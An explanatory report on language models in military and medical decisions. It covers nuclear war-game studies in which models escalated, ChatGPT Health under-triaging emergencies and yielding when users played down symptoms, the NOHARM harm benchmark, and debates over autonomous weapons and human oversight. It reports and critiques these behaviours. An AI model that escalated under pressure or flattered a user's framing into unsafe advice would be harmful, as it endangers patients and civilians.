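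Payne's rules also reward escalation. The more aggressive side gains ground, so a concession can only help indirectly. Threats against cities count in full only after one side has reached the level of tactical use, which gives a player another reason to escalate that far. The models did not see the scores behind each action, but they could see the territory change from turn to turn. The scenario texts encourage escalation too. One states that success "requires decisive nuclear action" before the opponent is ready, and another that "all options must be considered".

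That scenario and the other one with the strongest language both have deadlines, so GPT-5.2 may have changed its behaviour because of the stakes as much as the deadlines. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

The rules did not force the outcome, though. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about alliances, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. The three models also behaved differently under the same rules, so some of the escalation comes from the models.

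None of the simulations includes a real chain of command. In an actual crisis, intelligence staff, lawyers, ministers and allies would see a proposal before anyone acted on it, and the person deciding would have to live with the deaths. Payne writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of those decisions. The more immediate danger is that a model shapes the options a leader sees. The simulations provide little evidence of how much a leader would defer to the model.

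Payne had no human players either, so his results can't rule out that people who had to win under his rules would also have used nuclear weapons.

Results from such games can be stable within one design but change with another. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports stable findings across several models in a simple security game. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or betray each other, and found that changing only the format of a character's description altered the game's outcome.

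The studies do support the narrower conclusion that restraint in one test is weak evidence of restraint in another. An army that tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have thought it cautious. Jensen and colleagues also compared their eight models in pairs, and in 27 of the 28 pairs the two models gave measurably different advice on escalation. If an army replaces one model with another, its officers may get more aggressive recommendations even though no commander has changed the policy.

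### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

Unlike nuclear scenarios, medical test cases often have a right answer that doctors can agree on. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot for the public's health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how urgently the chatbot told people to seek care. Clinicians wrote 60 short cases across 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers presented each one under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. Three physicians had independently sorted the cases into non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent and emergency.

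The chatbot did well on the middle two groups. But it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies and too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Some summaries give 48% and 35% as failure rates, but these appear to be the shares it got right. The missed emergencies included breathing that was about to fail and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

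Its sensitivity to emergencies was therefore 48%. It also overreacted to minor complaints, so making it generally more cautious would not fix both problems.

The 52% should not be applied to emergencies in general. The cases were invented, and each appears 16 times, so a few difficult ones could account for much of that figure. The chatbot did recognise classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a physicians' review that found 5% to 13% of chatbot replies to real patients' questions unsafe, but that is a different task, so the figures are not directly comparable.

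The clearest sign that the chatbot tends to agree with the user comes from cases that played down the symptoms. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that this shifted the advice towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7. If the chatbot would otherwise recommend less urgent care in 5% of such cases, that odds ratio would raise the figure to about 38%. People who are frightened of hospital or don't want to make a fuss often play down their symptoms, and they may be the ones who most need to be told to go. The study found no significant effect of race or gender.

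These results describe the service shortly after its launch. OpenAI can change the model behind it at any time, so the results may not describe what a user gets today.

### Harmful advice and missing advice

A model can harm a patient by recommending something dangerous (an error of *commission*) or by failing to mention something the patient needs (an error of *omission*). Wu and colleagues built the NOHARM benchmark to count the two separately.

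The researchers started from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, and altered details so that nobody could identify the patients. This gave 100 cases in ten specialties, plus ten variants of each. For every case, they listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in total. Three physicians rated each action on a nine-point scale from clearly harmful to clearly necessary. Software then compared each model's written advice with the ratings. Recommending a harmful action counted as an error of commission, and leaving out a necessary one counted as an error of omission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating.

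Twenty notable language models and four specialised clinical tools, which look up medical sources before answering, gave advice that could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a doctor who checks only whether each recommendation is sound would miss most of them.

Wu and colleagues describe their scoring as very strict. The software often recorded an omission when a model implied an action without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the advice might have filled in automatically. So they warn against treating the percentages as rates of harm to real patients.

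A policy of doing nothing had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model. Even the worst model's advice might be an improvement for a patient who would otherwise wait months for a specialist, but it would probably mean worse care for one who can see a specialist tomorrow.

### Doctors and models on the same cases

The 2026 version of the study also tested 101 American physicians in general practice, internal medicine and emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary references and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The same software scored their plans against the same ratings.

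Physicians did better with access to GPT-5.4 than without AI, but still scored below leading models working alone. They often left out good recommendations the model gave them. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians and the model as they had used it.

This is good evidence that a current model can match or beat a generalist at writing a plan for a specialist's question, but some features of the test favour the models. Completeness earns points, and a model can write a long list in seconds. People and models got nearly the same instruction to be thorough, which helps, but a busy physician may still have stopped sooner. Eight language models produced the list of possible actions, so a good idea that occurred only to a physician might have earned no credit. The test also didn't compare the models with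 the specialists who normally answer such questions.

Answering the NOHARM cases is also a different job from triage. Those cases were mostly puzzling but not urgent, and a doctor had already examined the patient and decided what to report. When a member of the public types in symptoms, no doctor has done either. Ranji, one of the researchers behind NOHARM, judges in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that human clinicians are currently better than AI at real-world triage, which need not contradict the NOHARM findings.

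### Too little alarm in one field, too much in the other

ChatGPT Health under-reacted to emergencies, while the models in the war games escalated. Any of several causes could plausibly explain both behaviors.

The models' choices may reflect their training text. In a report published with Ramaswamy and colleagues' triage study, a peer reviewer thought that the tendency towards middling answers probably reflected the mix of cases in the training data. Most health complaints that people write about are neither trivial nor deadly. Writing about nuclear strategy includes a large Cold War literature that treats tactical weapons as usable, and Payne mentions this as one possible explanation for his results.

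Models may instead be following the framing they receive. A patient who says the pain is probably nothing gets calmer advice, and a simulated leader who hears that this is the last chance to win gets a plan for winning. This tendency would explain errors in both directions, and it fits Touchent's finding that adding one instruction can more than double the launch rate.

Neither explanation has direct evidence. The studies used different models, kinds of question and scoring methods. The contrast also has exceptions, since ChatGPT Health over-reacted to most non-urgent cases and GPT-5.2 was too restrained in games without deadlines. To show a common cause, researchers would need to give one model both military and medical decisions and vary the framing in the same way for each, for example by having the user play the danger down, describe it neutrally or play it up. If the advice changed with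 the user's framing in both fields, that would strongly support the second explanation.

### Checks before anyone relies on the answers

Testing a language model requires more than a set of cases with known answers. Jensen and colleagues recommend asking each question several times, shuffling the order of any options, varying which country the model advises, and checking whether a fixed list of options omits answers the model would otherwise give. A hospital can run similar tests by changing details that should not matter and by having the patient in a test case insist that nothing is wrong. Testers should use the same language as users and work under the same time pressure.

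A second model can catch some errors. In NOHARM, having one model review another's advice improved the result if the final reviewer was a strong model, and it helped more than having a model review its own advice. Models from different companies seem to make partly different mistakes. But a second model given the same incomplete description of the patient can't supply the missing information.

Software could also show users how much the model's answers vary. If it asks the model the same question five times, and three answers advise waiting while two advise threatening force, the officer should see that split, not just one answer.

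## Which decisions may be left to a machine

Tests of how often a system is right help people decide how much authority to give it, but they can't settle the question, because two people can accept the same error rate and still disagree about whether a machine should decide alone. In war, people mostly disagree about whether a machine should decide to kill. In medicine, they disagree about what patients lose when no clinician decides, and whether that loss is worse than waiting months to see one.

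### Whether a machine may decide to kill

Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, made the best-known argument against delegation in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. Law sometimes permits killing in war, but Heyns argued that a person should make the decision to kill, because only a person can grasp what it means to end a life and have it on their conscience. A weapon that compares sensor readings with a target profile can't do this. In his view, being killed by such a weapon reduces a person to an object that fits a description, which violates their dignity even if they are a combatant and the weapon works perfectly.

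Opponents also argue that machines can't judge context or show mercy. In *Army of None* (2018), the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre recalls a girl of five or six who circled his sniper team in the Afghan mountains with a few goats while reporting the team's position to Taliban fighters by radio. Scharre thinks the law of war allowed his team to shoot her, since she was scouting for the enemy and the law sets no minimum age for a combatant. Nobody on the team suggested shooting her. A machine that followed the law exactly might have fired. Programmers could forbid attacks on children, but they would have to foresee every other case in which a decent soldier would choose not to take a lawful shot.

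Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, makes the opposing case that machines might one day behave better in war than people do, though not perfectly. He argues that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and revenge, and tend to see what they expect to see. A machine doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is clearly identified, even if the delay gets it destroyed. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq in which about 10% of soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property.

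His supporters can answer the dignity argument by pointing out that a gunner who shells a map reference doesn't consider the individuals there either, yet few people think artillery is wrong for that reason. And if an autonomous weapon would kill five civilians in an operation where soldiers would kill ten, anyone who says killing must never be delegated has to accept five more deaths, and would struggle to justify them to the families. Heyns's side can reply that the gunner's commander at least chose that place at that time, and that some acts, such as torture, stay wrong even when they would save lives. Further evidence seems unlikely to resolve this disagreement.

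Arkin's argument depends more on evidence, and there is little of it. The figures of five and ten are invented, and no published field data show that autonomous weapons harm fewer civilians than trained soldiers do. A remotely piloted drone also keeps its operator out of danger, so the operator can wait as long as a machine could before firing. Soldiers' fear is therefore a better reason to move them away from the fight than to remove their judgement. The case for autonomy needs other grounds, such as attacks too fast for people to answer or jammed radio links. Autonomous weapons also do not stop a commander from permitting too many civilian deaths, and they remove the soldier who might have refused the order.

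The dignity argument and the claim that machines misread context are both weakest against a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, since missiles raise no question of dignity or mercy. Both are strongest against weapons that hunt people. If machines got better at reading context, that claim would weaken but the dignity argument would not.

### Whether a machine may treat a patient

The World Health Organization projects a worldwide shortage of about 11 million health workers by 2030, mostly in poorer countries. Without a machine's decision, many patients would get no decision at all. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-through for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered an autonomous AI eye exam at an ordinary clinic visit completed it, while 22% of those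 referred to an eye specialist instead completed an exam within six months. The trial did not measure whether anyone's sight was saved.

People who want a clinician to decide point out that diagnosis is only part of care. A doctor chooses what to ask, notices that a man who says he is fine has lost weight, and helps him choose between a longer life and a more comfortable one. ChatGPT Health tended to give less urgent advice when friends or family in a test case played down the symptoms, whereas a good doctor would have asked the patient more questions.

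Supporters of automation can accept that care needs human contact and reply that some medical tasks need very little. Reading a retinal photograph involves no conversation, and leaving it to software gives the doctor more time for patients who need to talk. Patients can also consent to a machine's decision, so the dignity argument has less force in medicine than in war. Some may prefer software to a stranger when the subject is embarrassing.

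A shortage of doctors best justifies leaving a decision to a machine when the patient would otherwise get no care and someone can act on the result. It does not justify replacing a doctor who is available. Screening software is of little use in a region with no eye surgeons to treat the patients it refers. A government with a cheap chatbot may also stop trying to recruit doctors for poor districts, so that mainly richer patients would see a doctor.

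### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, already requires states to check new weapons before using them. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Its lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and limit its effects.

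Test firings largely answer the last question for a rifle. An autonomous weapon's performance depends much more on its surroundings, so a drone that reliably finds tanks in a desert may fail in a suburb full of lorries. The lawyers can approve it for deserts only, but commanders then have to respect that limit. If engineers retrain the software, the earlier review may no longer apply, and the state should repeat it.

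Article 36 leaves each state to judge its own weapons, and no state has to publish the result. The United States has never ratified the protocol, though the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy. It is unclear whether the article covers targeting software such as Lavender, which shapes how an army fights but doesn't fire anything itself.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires engineers to design autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government white paper for the treaty talks explains that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of combat and even functions of the same weapon. It adds that human judgement does not require manual control and can consist of a commander's decision about how, when, where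 and why to use the weapon.

A ship's captain who switches an air-defence gun to automatic has therefore exercised judgement, even if nobody approves the individual shots. The phrase is flexible enough for the policy to cover both a missile-defence gun and a tank-hunting drone, but it rules out very little on its own. The directive also requires senior officials to approve most lethal autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some defences of ships and bases are exempt, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

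Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the 2012 wording, with its ambiguities, when it revised the directive. It also objected that the directive allows the weapons to be sold abroad, after which the United States no longer has exclusive control of them.

The directive applies only to weapons. Maven proposes targets but does not launch anything, so the directive appears not to cover it, although it had a larger part in the Minab strike than any autonomous weapon did. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls for treating the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring systems like Maven under the directive.

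President Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, but no revised text appears to be public, so outsiders can still judge only the 2023 version. Congress may write part of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate committee's draft defence bill that would keep "ultimate human responsibility" with commanders and operators and require "appropriate levels of human judgment" by statute. The Pentagon could not then drop that phrase by itself, but the wording would be as flexible as before.

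### The Red Cross's two bans

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty banning two kinds of autonomous weapons: those whose effects users can't adequately predict and those that target people directly. States could still use other autonomous weapons under restrictions. In its 2021 position, the ICRC suggested limits on the kinds of target, the area and duration of an attack, and use near civilians, along with human supervision that allows someone to step in.

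Applied to systems of the kinds discussed so far, the proposal would probably work as follows.

| System | What it attacks | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot in automatic mode | Missiles and aircraft | Permitted, with restrictions |
| Harpy drone | Radars | Permitted, with restrictions |
| A drone that searches for individual soldiers and attacks them | People | Banned |
| A weapon whose software keeps learning during combat | Anything | Banned if users can't predict its effects |
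| Lavender, as the Israeli officers described it | Nothing directly; it marks people for human approval | Outside both bans |

The ban on targeting people follows the moral arguments closely, but it would be difficult to verify. A drone that waits for its operator's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update may be enough to turn one into the other. The distinction between people and objects is also not always clear, since a weapon that attacks a tank kills the crew.

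### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, asked states for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol based on those elements.

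Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and under the CCW's consensus rule any member can block a decision. In earlier rounds all three had argued that the existing law of war is enough, and the United States had added that autonomy could make attacks more precise. States developing these weapons also have an interest in keeping their options open.

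The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. The delegates reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", according to Anews, although the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

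The ICRC also noted that in October 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, far more than the 100 or so that pushed for binding rules in Geneva. The most likely explanation is that a general call for an instrument commits a government to less than a treaty timetable does.

A majority that large could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, in a forum where no single country has a veto. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in 1997, after the CCW had produced only restrictions. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and the countries most advanced in autonomous weapons might stay out of a new one too. Waiting for them is also risky, because armies may have built their plans around these weapons by 2028.

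### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, have fought over the same issue in a contract. American defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the terms. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

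In a memorandum of 9 January, Defense Secretary Hegseth directed the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract within 180 days and to use only models free of company policies that might limit lawful military applications (Department of War, 2026). He described military AI as a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

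At a meeting on 24 February, he told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that no supplier would have a veto over the department, and he gave the company three days. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but wrote that current models are not reliable enough for them and that the necessary guardrails don't exist. He also said the department had not accepted his offer of joint research on reliability. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the latest contract wording had made "virtually no progress" on either limit.

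Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons is therefore about reliability, and better models could remove it. He does not argue that killing must never be delegated. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose. The two sides may have disagreed more about who could later change what Claude does than about what it should do this year.

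Joel Thayer sides with the Pentagon in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a company can't embed itself in military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations. This is a serious point, because voters can't remove a chief executive as they can a president. But no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 itself, so "any lawful use" would let the department set much of the limit. A supplier's terms are not a dependable limit either, because the Pentagon can choose another supplier. By 1 May, it had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies for its classified systems, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho's analysis for Congress.

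On 27 February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and had it designated a supply chain risk, which shuts it out of defence contracts. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks, justified this in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation and that it had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. He later said the second claim was based on a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. The California court found no evidence that the company had sought any control beyond its usage policies. It also found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model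 once the Pentagon has deployed it.

The Pentagon had used two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. On 27 August, the California court ruled one designation unlawful, partly because it was retaliation for public criticism and partly because that law concerns sabotage by an adversary. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the second law as requiring no hostile intent. The majority found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. The dissenting judge thought this law required malice too. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had by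 then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model. But the majority thought it enough that the company trains the model and could in theory supply updates.

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one judge in the majority called the technology a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Amodei also opposes autonomous weapons because he considers models unreliable. The two worries differ, since refusing an order is a different failure from attacking the wrong building. But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, so anyone who distrusts Claude because it is unpredictable has reason to distrust its competitors too.

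On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would discourage AI companies from setting safeguards (their brief is summarised in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026) thought it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

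That same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk because it barred uses such as battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are broader than the two limits in the court record, and he may have been thinking of the company's stricter commercial terms. The judges were asked only whether the government had lawfully excluded a supplier, so neither ruling decides whether a language model may select targets.

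### When medical software needs permission

A company that wants software to make medical decisions in the United States may need permission from both the FDA, which regulates products, and the states, which license the people who practise medicine.

Software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information such as patient records or guidelines, and must make recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation without relying primarily on the software. IDx-DR does not qualify because it analyses photographs and makes the screening decision itself.

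The exemption makes sense if doctors review the reasons, but software that lets them do so can qualify even if they are too busy to do it. The same act exempts administrative software, including programs that analyse past insurance claims to predict future use of care. Tools like the cost-based ranking software, and perhaps nH Predict, can therefore affect who gets treatment without any FDA test of their accuracy. General chatbots are harder to classify, because the FDA looks at what a maker intends its product to do, and OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment.

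US federal law requires prescriptions to come from a state-licensed practitioner. States license human beings, and FDA authorisation doesn't give software a medical licence. H.R. 238, a House bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system count as a prescriber if the FDA had authorised it and the state allowed it. The bill does not appear to have left committee, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Utah has meanwhile used state powers to run its pilot of AI prescription renewals, which faces a legal challenge.

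H.R. 238 would require two checks before a machine could prescribe drugs, but it leaves the hardest choices to the agencies. It does not distinguish between renewing a blood pressure drug that a patient has taken for years and starting someone on an opioid. States could make that distinction themselves, and they might make it differently.

### Laws that keep a person in the decision

Several US states have limited the use of AI in health insurance decisions. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified health professional may refuse, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. An insurer may use AI in the review, but the tool must consider the patient's own records and can't rely only on group data. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have passed related laws.

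State laws like these would probably not have helped Gene Lokken, the 91-year-old whose rehabilitation coverage UnitedHealthcare ended, because federal rules largely displace state law for Medicare Advantage plans. Those federal rules impose a similar duty. Medicare's administrators told insurers in 2024 that an algorithm may help predict the length of a stay, but the prediction alone can't justify ending a patient's care. The state and federal rules specify who must decide or what they must consider, but they don't set a minimum time for the review, so an insurer might comply even if its clinician only glances at the software's answer before approving it.

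Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. In most cases, the article does not require a person to approve each decision, so a system that acts under supervision can comply. High-risk uses include sorting emergency patients by urgency and deciding who qualifies for public health care.

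These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the act lists by purpose, such as emergency triage. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval under EU law, a group that has included many medical devices. European hospitals therefore have to rely on existing medical device and data protection rules for now.

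The act also excludes AI used only for military purposes. It will require European hospitals that sort emergency patients with software to give staff the means to overrule it, but it will not require the same for military software that ranks targets.

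## Ways of placing a human in the decision

A law can require human oversight without specifying what the person does. A doctor overseeing software that writes prescriptions might sign each one before a pharmacist fills it, or might read a few dozen of them a month later, after the patients have taken the pills.

Armed forces and clinics mostly use six arrangements, often several at once. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work to list four things any overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, self-control (which exhaustion can remove) and the will to do the job properly. An organisation can provide much of this by giving people time, information and authority to refuse, but they must be able to use that authority in practice. If UnitedHealth disciplined staff who departed from its software's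 forecasts, as the families suing it allege, those staff had only formal authority to overrule the software.

| Arrangement | What it needs | A sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every decision | Time to examine each case, information from outside the software, freedom to refuse without penalty | Reviewers approve nearly everything within seconds, including errors that testers have planted |
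| Supervision with a stop control | Enough seconds to react, a view of what the system is about to do, standing permission to stop it | Operators press stop only after the harm |
| Referral of uncertain cases | Software that is less confident when it is likely to be wrong, and a person with time to take the case and decide it freely | Serious errors turn up among the cases the software kept |
| Review of a sample | Randomly chosen cases, time to read them, news of what happened afterwards, power to suspend the system | Accidents reveal a fault that months of samples missed |
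| Autonomy in stages | Pass marks fixed beforehand, time to collect enough cases, someone independent who can refuse the next stage | The system advances because a date or a case count has arrived |
| Limits on place, time and type of case | Time to plan, knowledge of who and what will be inside the limits, authority to enforce them | Exceptions multiply, or the system acts outside its limits |

### Approving every decision

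Human approval can stop an error before it does harm, and it leaves little doubt about who agreed to the decision. But it can add errors, because reviewers sometimes overturn correct recommendations.

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. Reviewers look at all 1,000 and mistakenly overturn 2% of the 950 correct ones, which creates 19 new errors. If they catch 60% of the wrong ones, 20 errors remain, and the total falls from 50 to 39. If they catch only 20%, 40 remain and the total rises to 59, more than the 50 there would be without review.

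Review reduces the number of errors only if

c·w > f·(1 − w)

where w is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, and f is the share of right ones that they overturn. In this example, reviewers have to catch more than 38% of the wrong recommendations. Better software makes this harder. If only ten of the 1,000 were wrong, the same reviewers would overturn about 20 right ones, so they would do more harm than good by this count even if they caught all ten.

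But this count gives every error the same weight. If the recommendations are air strikes and overturning one only postpones it, 40 wrong strikes and 19 postponed ones are much better than 50 wrong strikes. If the recommendations are warnings that a patient is about to stop breathing, overturning a correct one could kill the patient. As with a threshold, the answer depends on how bad each kind of error is.

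Human review also takes time. One person can review 1,000 recommendations in 5.6 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts, at ten minutes each. A US admiral has said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If so, giving each a ten-minute review would require 167 people working at all times. A commander who promises that a human approves every target should be able to say how many reviewers there are.

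People also dislike this kind of work. Faas and colleagues gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had graded, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops were small and the stakes were lower than in war or health care, but a reviewer who finds the work pointless may soon stop doing it carefully.

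### Supervising a gun that fires by itself

Some attacks happen too fast for a human to approve each defensive shot. An anti-ship missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears on radar 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds. In that time a crew would have to notice it, check that it isn't a friendly aircraft, get permission and fire. They might have to do this for several missiles at once.

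Warships carry guns such as the American Phalanx, which can run under human supervision. Its radar searches for objects closing fast on the ship, its computer works out which are threats, and the gun fires without waiting for an order. The crew decide when to switch on the automatic mode, and they can stop it from firing. This arrangement suits a ship at sea fairly well because the gun has a short range, its usual targets are missiles with nobody on board, and the crew can warn friendly aircraft to stay away.

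The stop control is the weakest part of the arrangement. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American battleship Missouri came under missile attack and released chaff, a cloud of material that confuses radar. A nearby frigate, the Jarrett, had its Phalanx in automatic mode. According to the Pentagon's review of depleted uranium use in that war, the gun fired at the chaff and several rounds hit the Missouri. A Phalanx fires at least 50 rounds a second, so if an operator takes two seconds to react, it has already fired at least 100.

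Most of the useful human control over such a gun comes earlier, when the crew find out what the ships around them are doing and choose whether to switch it on. A stop button works better against a fault that develops slowly, such as a radar that keeps showing false tracks.

Some people with diabetes wear insulin pumps that work similarly. A sensor measures glucose every few minutes, the pump adjusts the dose, and the wearer can suspend the pump. Insulin acts over hours, so a wearer who is awake usually has time to notice a problem and eat something, but one who is asleep depends on the alarm.

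### Ukrainian drones that steer the last stretch

Ukrainian forces divide the work at a different point. Their pilots fly small explosive drones through a video link, but the link often fails near the target because the enemy jams it or the drone drops behind a hill. Some drones therefore carry *terminal guidance*, which is software for the final approach. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software follows that patch of the picture from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the link breaks.

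Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. No independent trial appears to have checked those rates, and jamming and software have both changed since. Still, raising the success rate from 15% to 75% would cut the average number of drones a unit needs for each hit from nearly seven to fewer than two, which explains the appeal of autonomous navigation.

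When a pilot marks a target and software steers the drone to it, a person still chooses what to attack, so the drone counts as a semi-autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definitions. But the pilot may lose the chance to change their mind after marking the target. A drone flying at 72 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 25 seconds. If the pilot marks the target from two kilometres away, the flight takes 100 seconds, long enough for a family car to pull up beside a parked truck. The software can also mistakenly switch from the marked object to a similar one that passes in front of it.

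The arrangement therefore requires that the pilot has a clear picture when choosing the target, that the flight afterwards is short, and that the pilot is allowed to decline a doubtful target. A hit on anything other than the marked object shows that the arrangement has failed. Someone has to film the strike from another drone to detect such hits, because the attacking drone may no longer be sending video.

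Software that recognises tanks could pick another tank by itself after losing the first one, but software that only follows a marked patch can't search for a new target.

### The reported attack in Libya

The best-known claim that a weapon has hunted people by itself comes from Libya. In March 2020, the UN-recognised government counter-attacked the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander who had been trying to take Tripoli. A year later, the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya reported to the Security Council that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Turkish Kargu-2 had hunted down Haftar's retreating convoys. The panel said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". Several news outlets took this to mean that a machine had, for the first time, chosen to kill someone.

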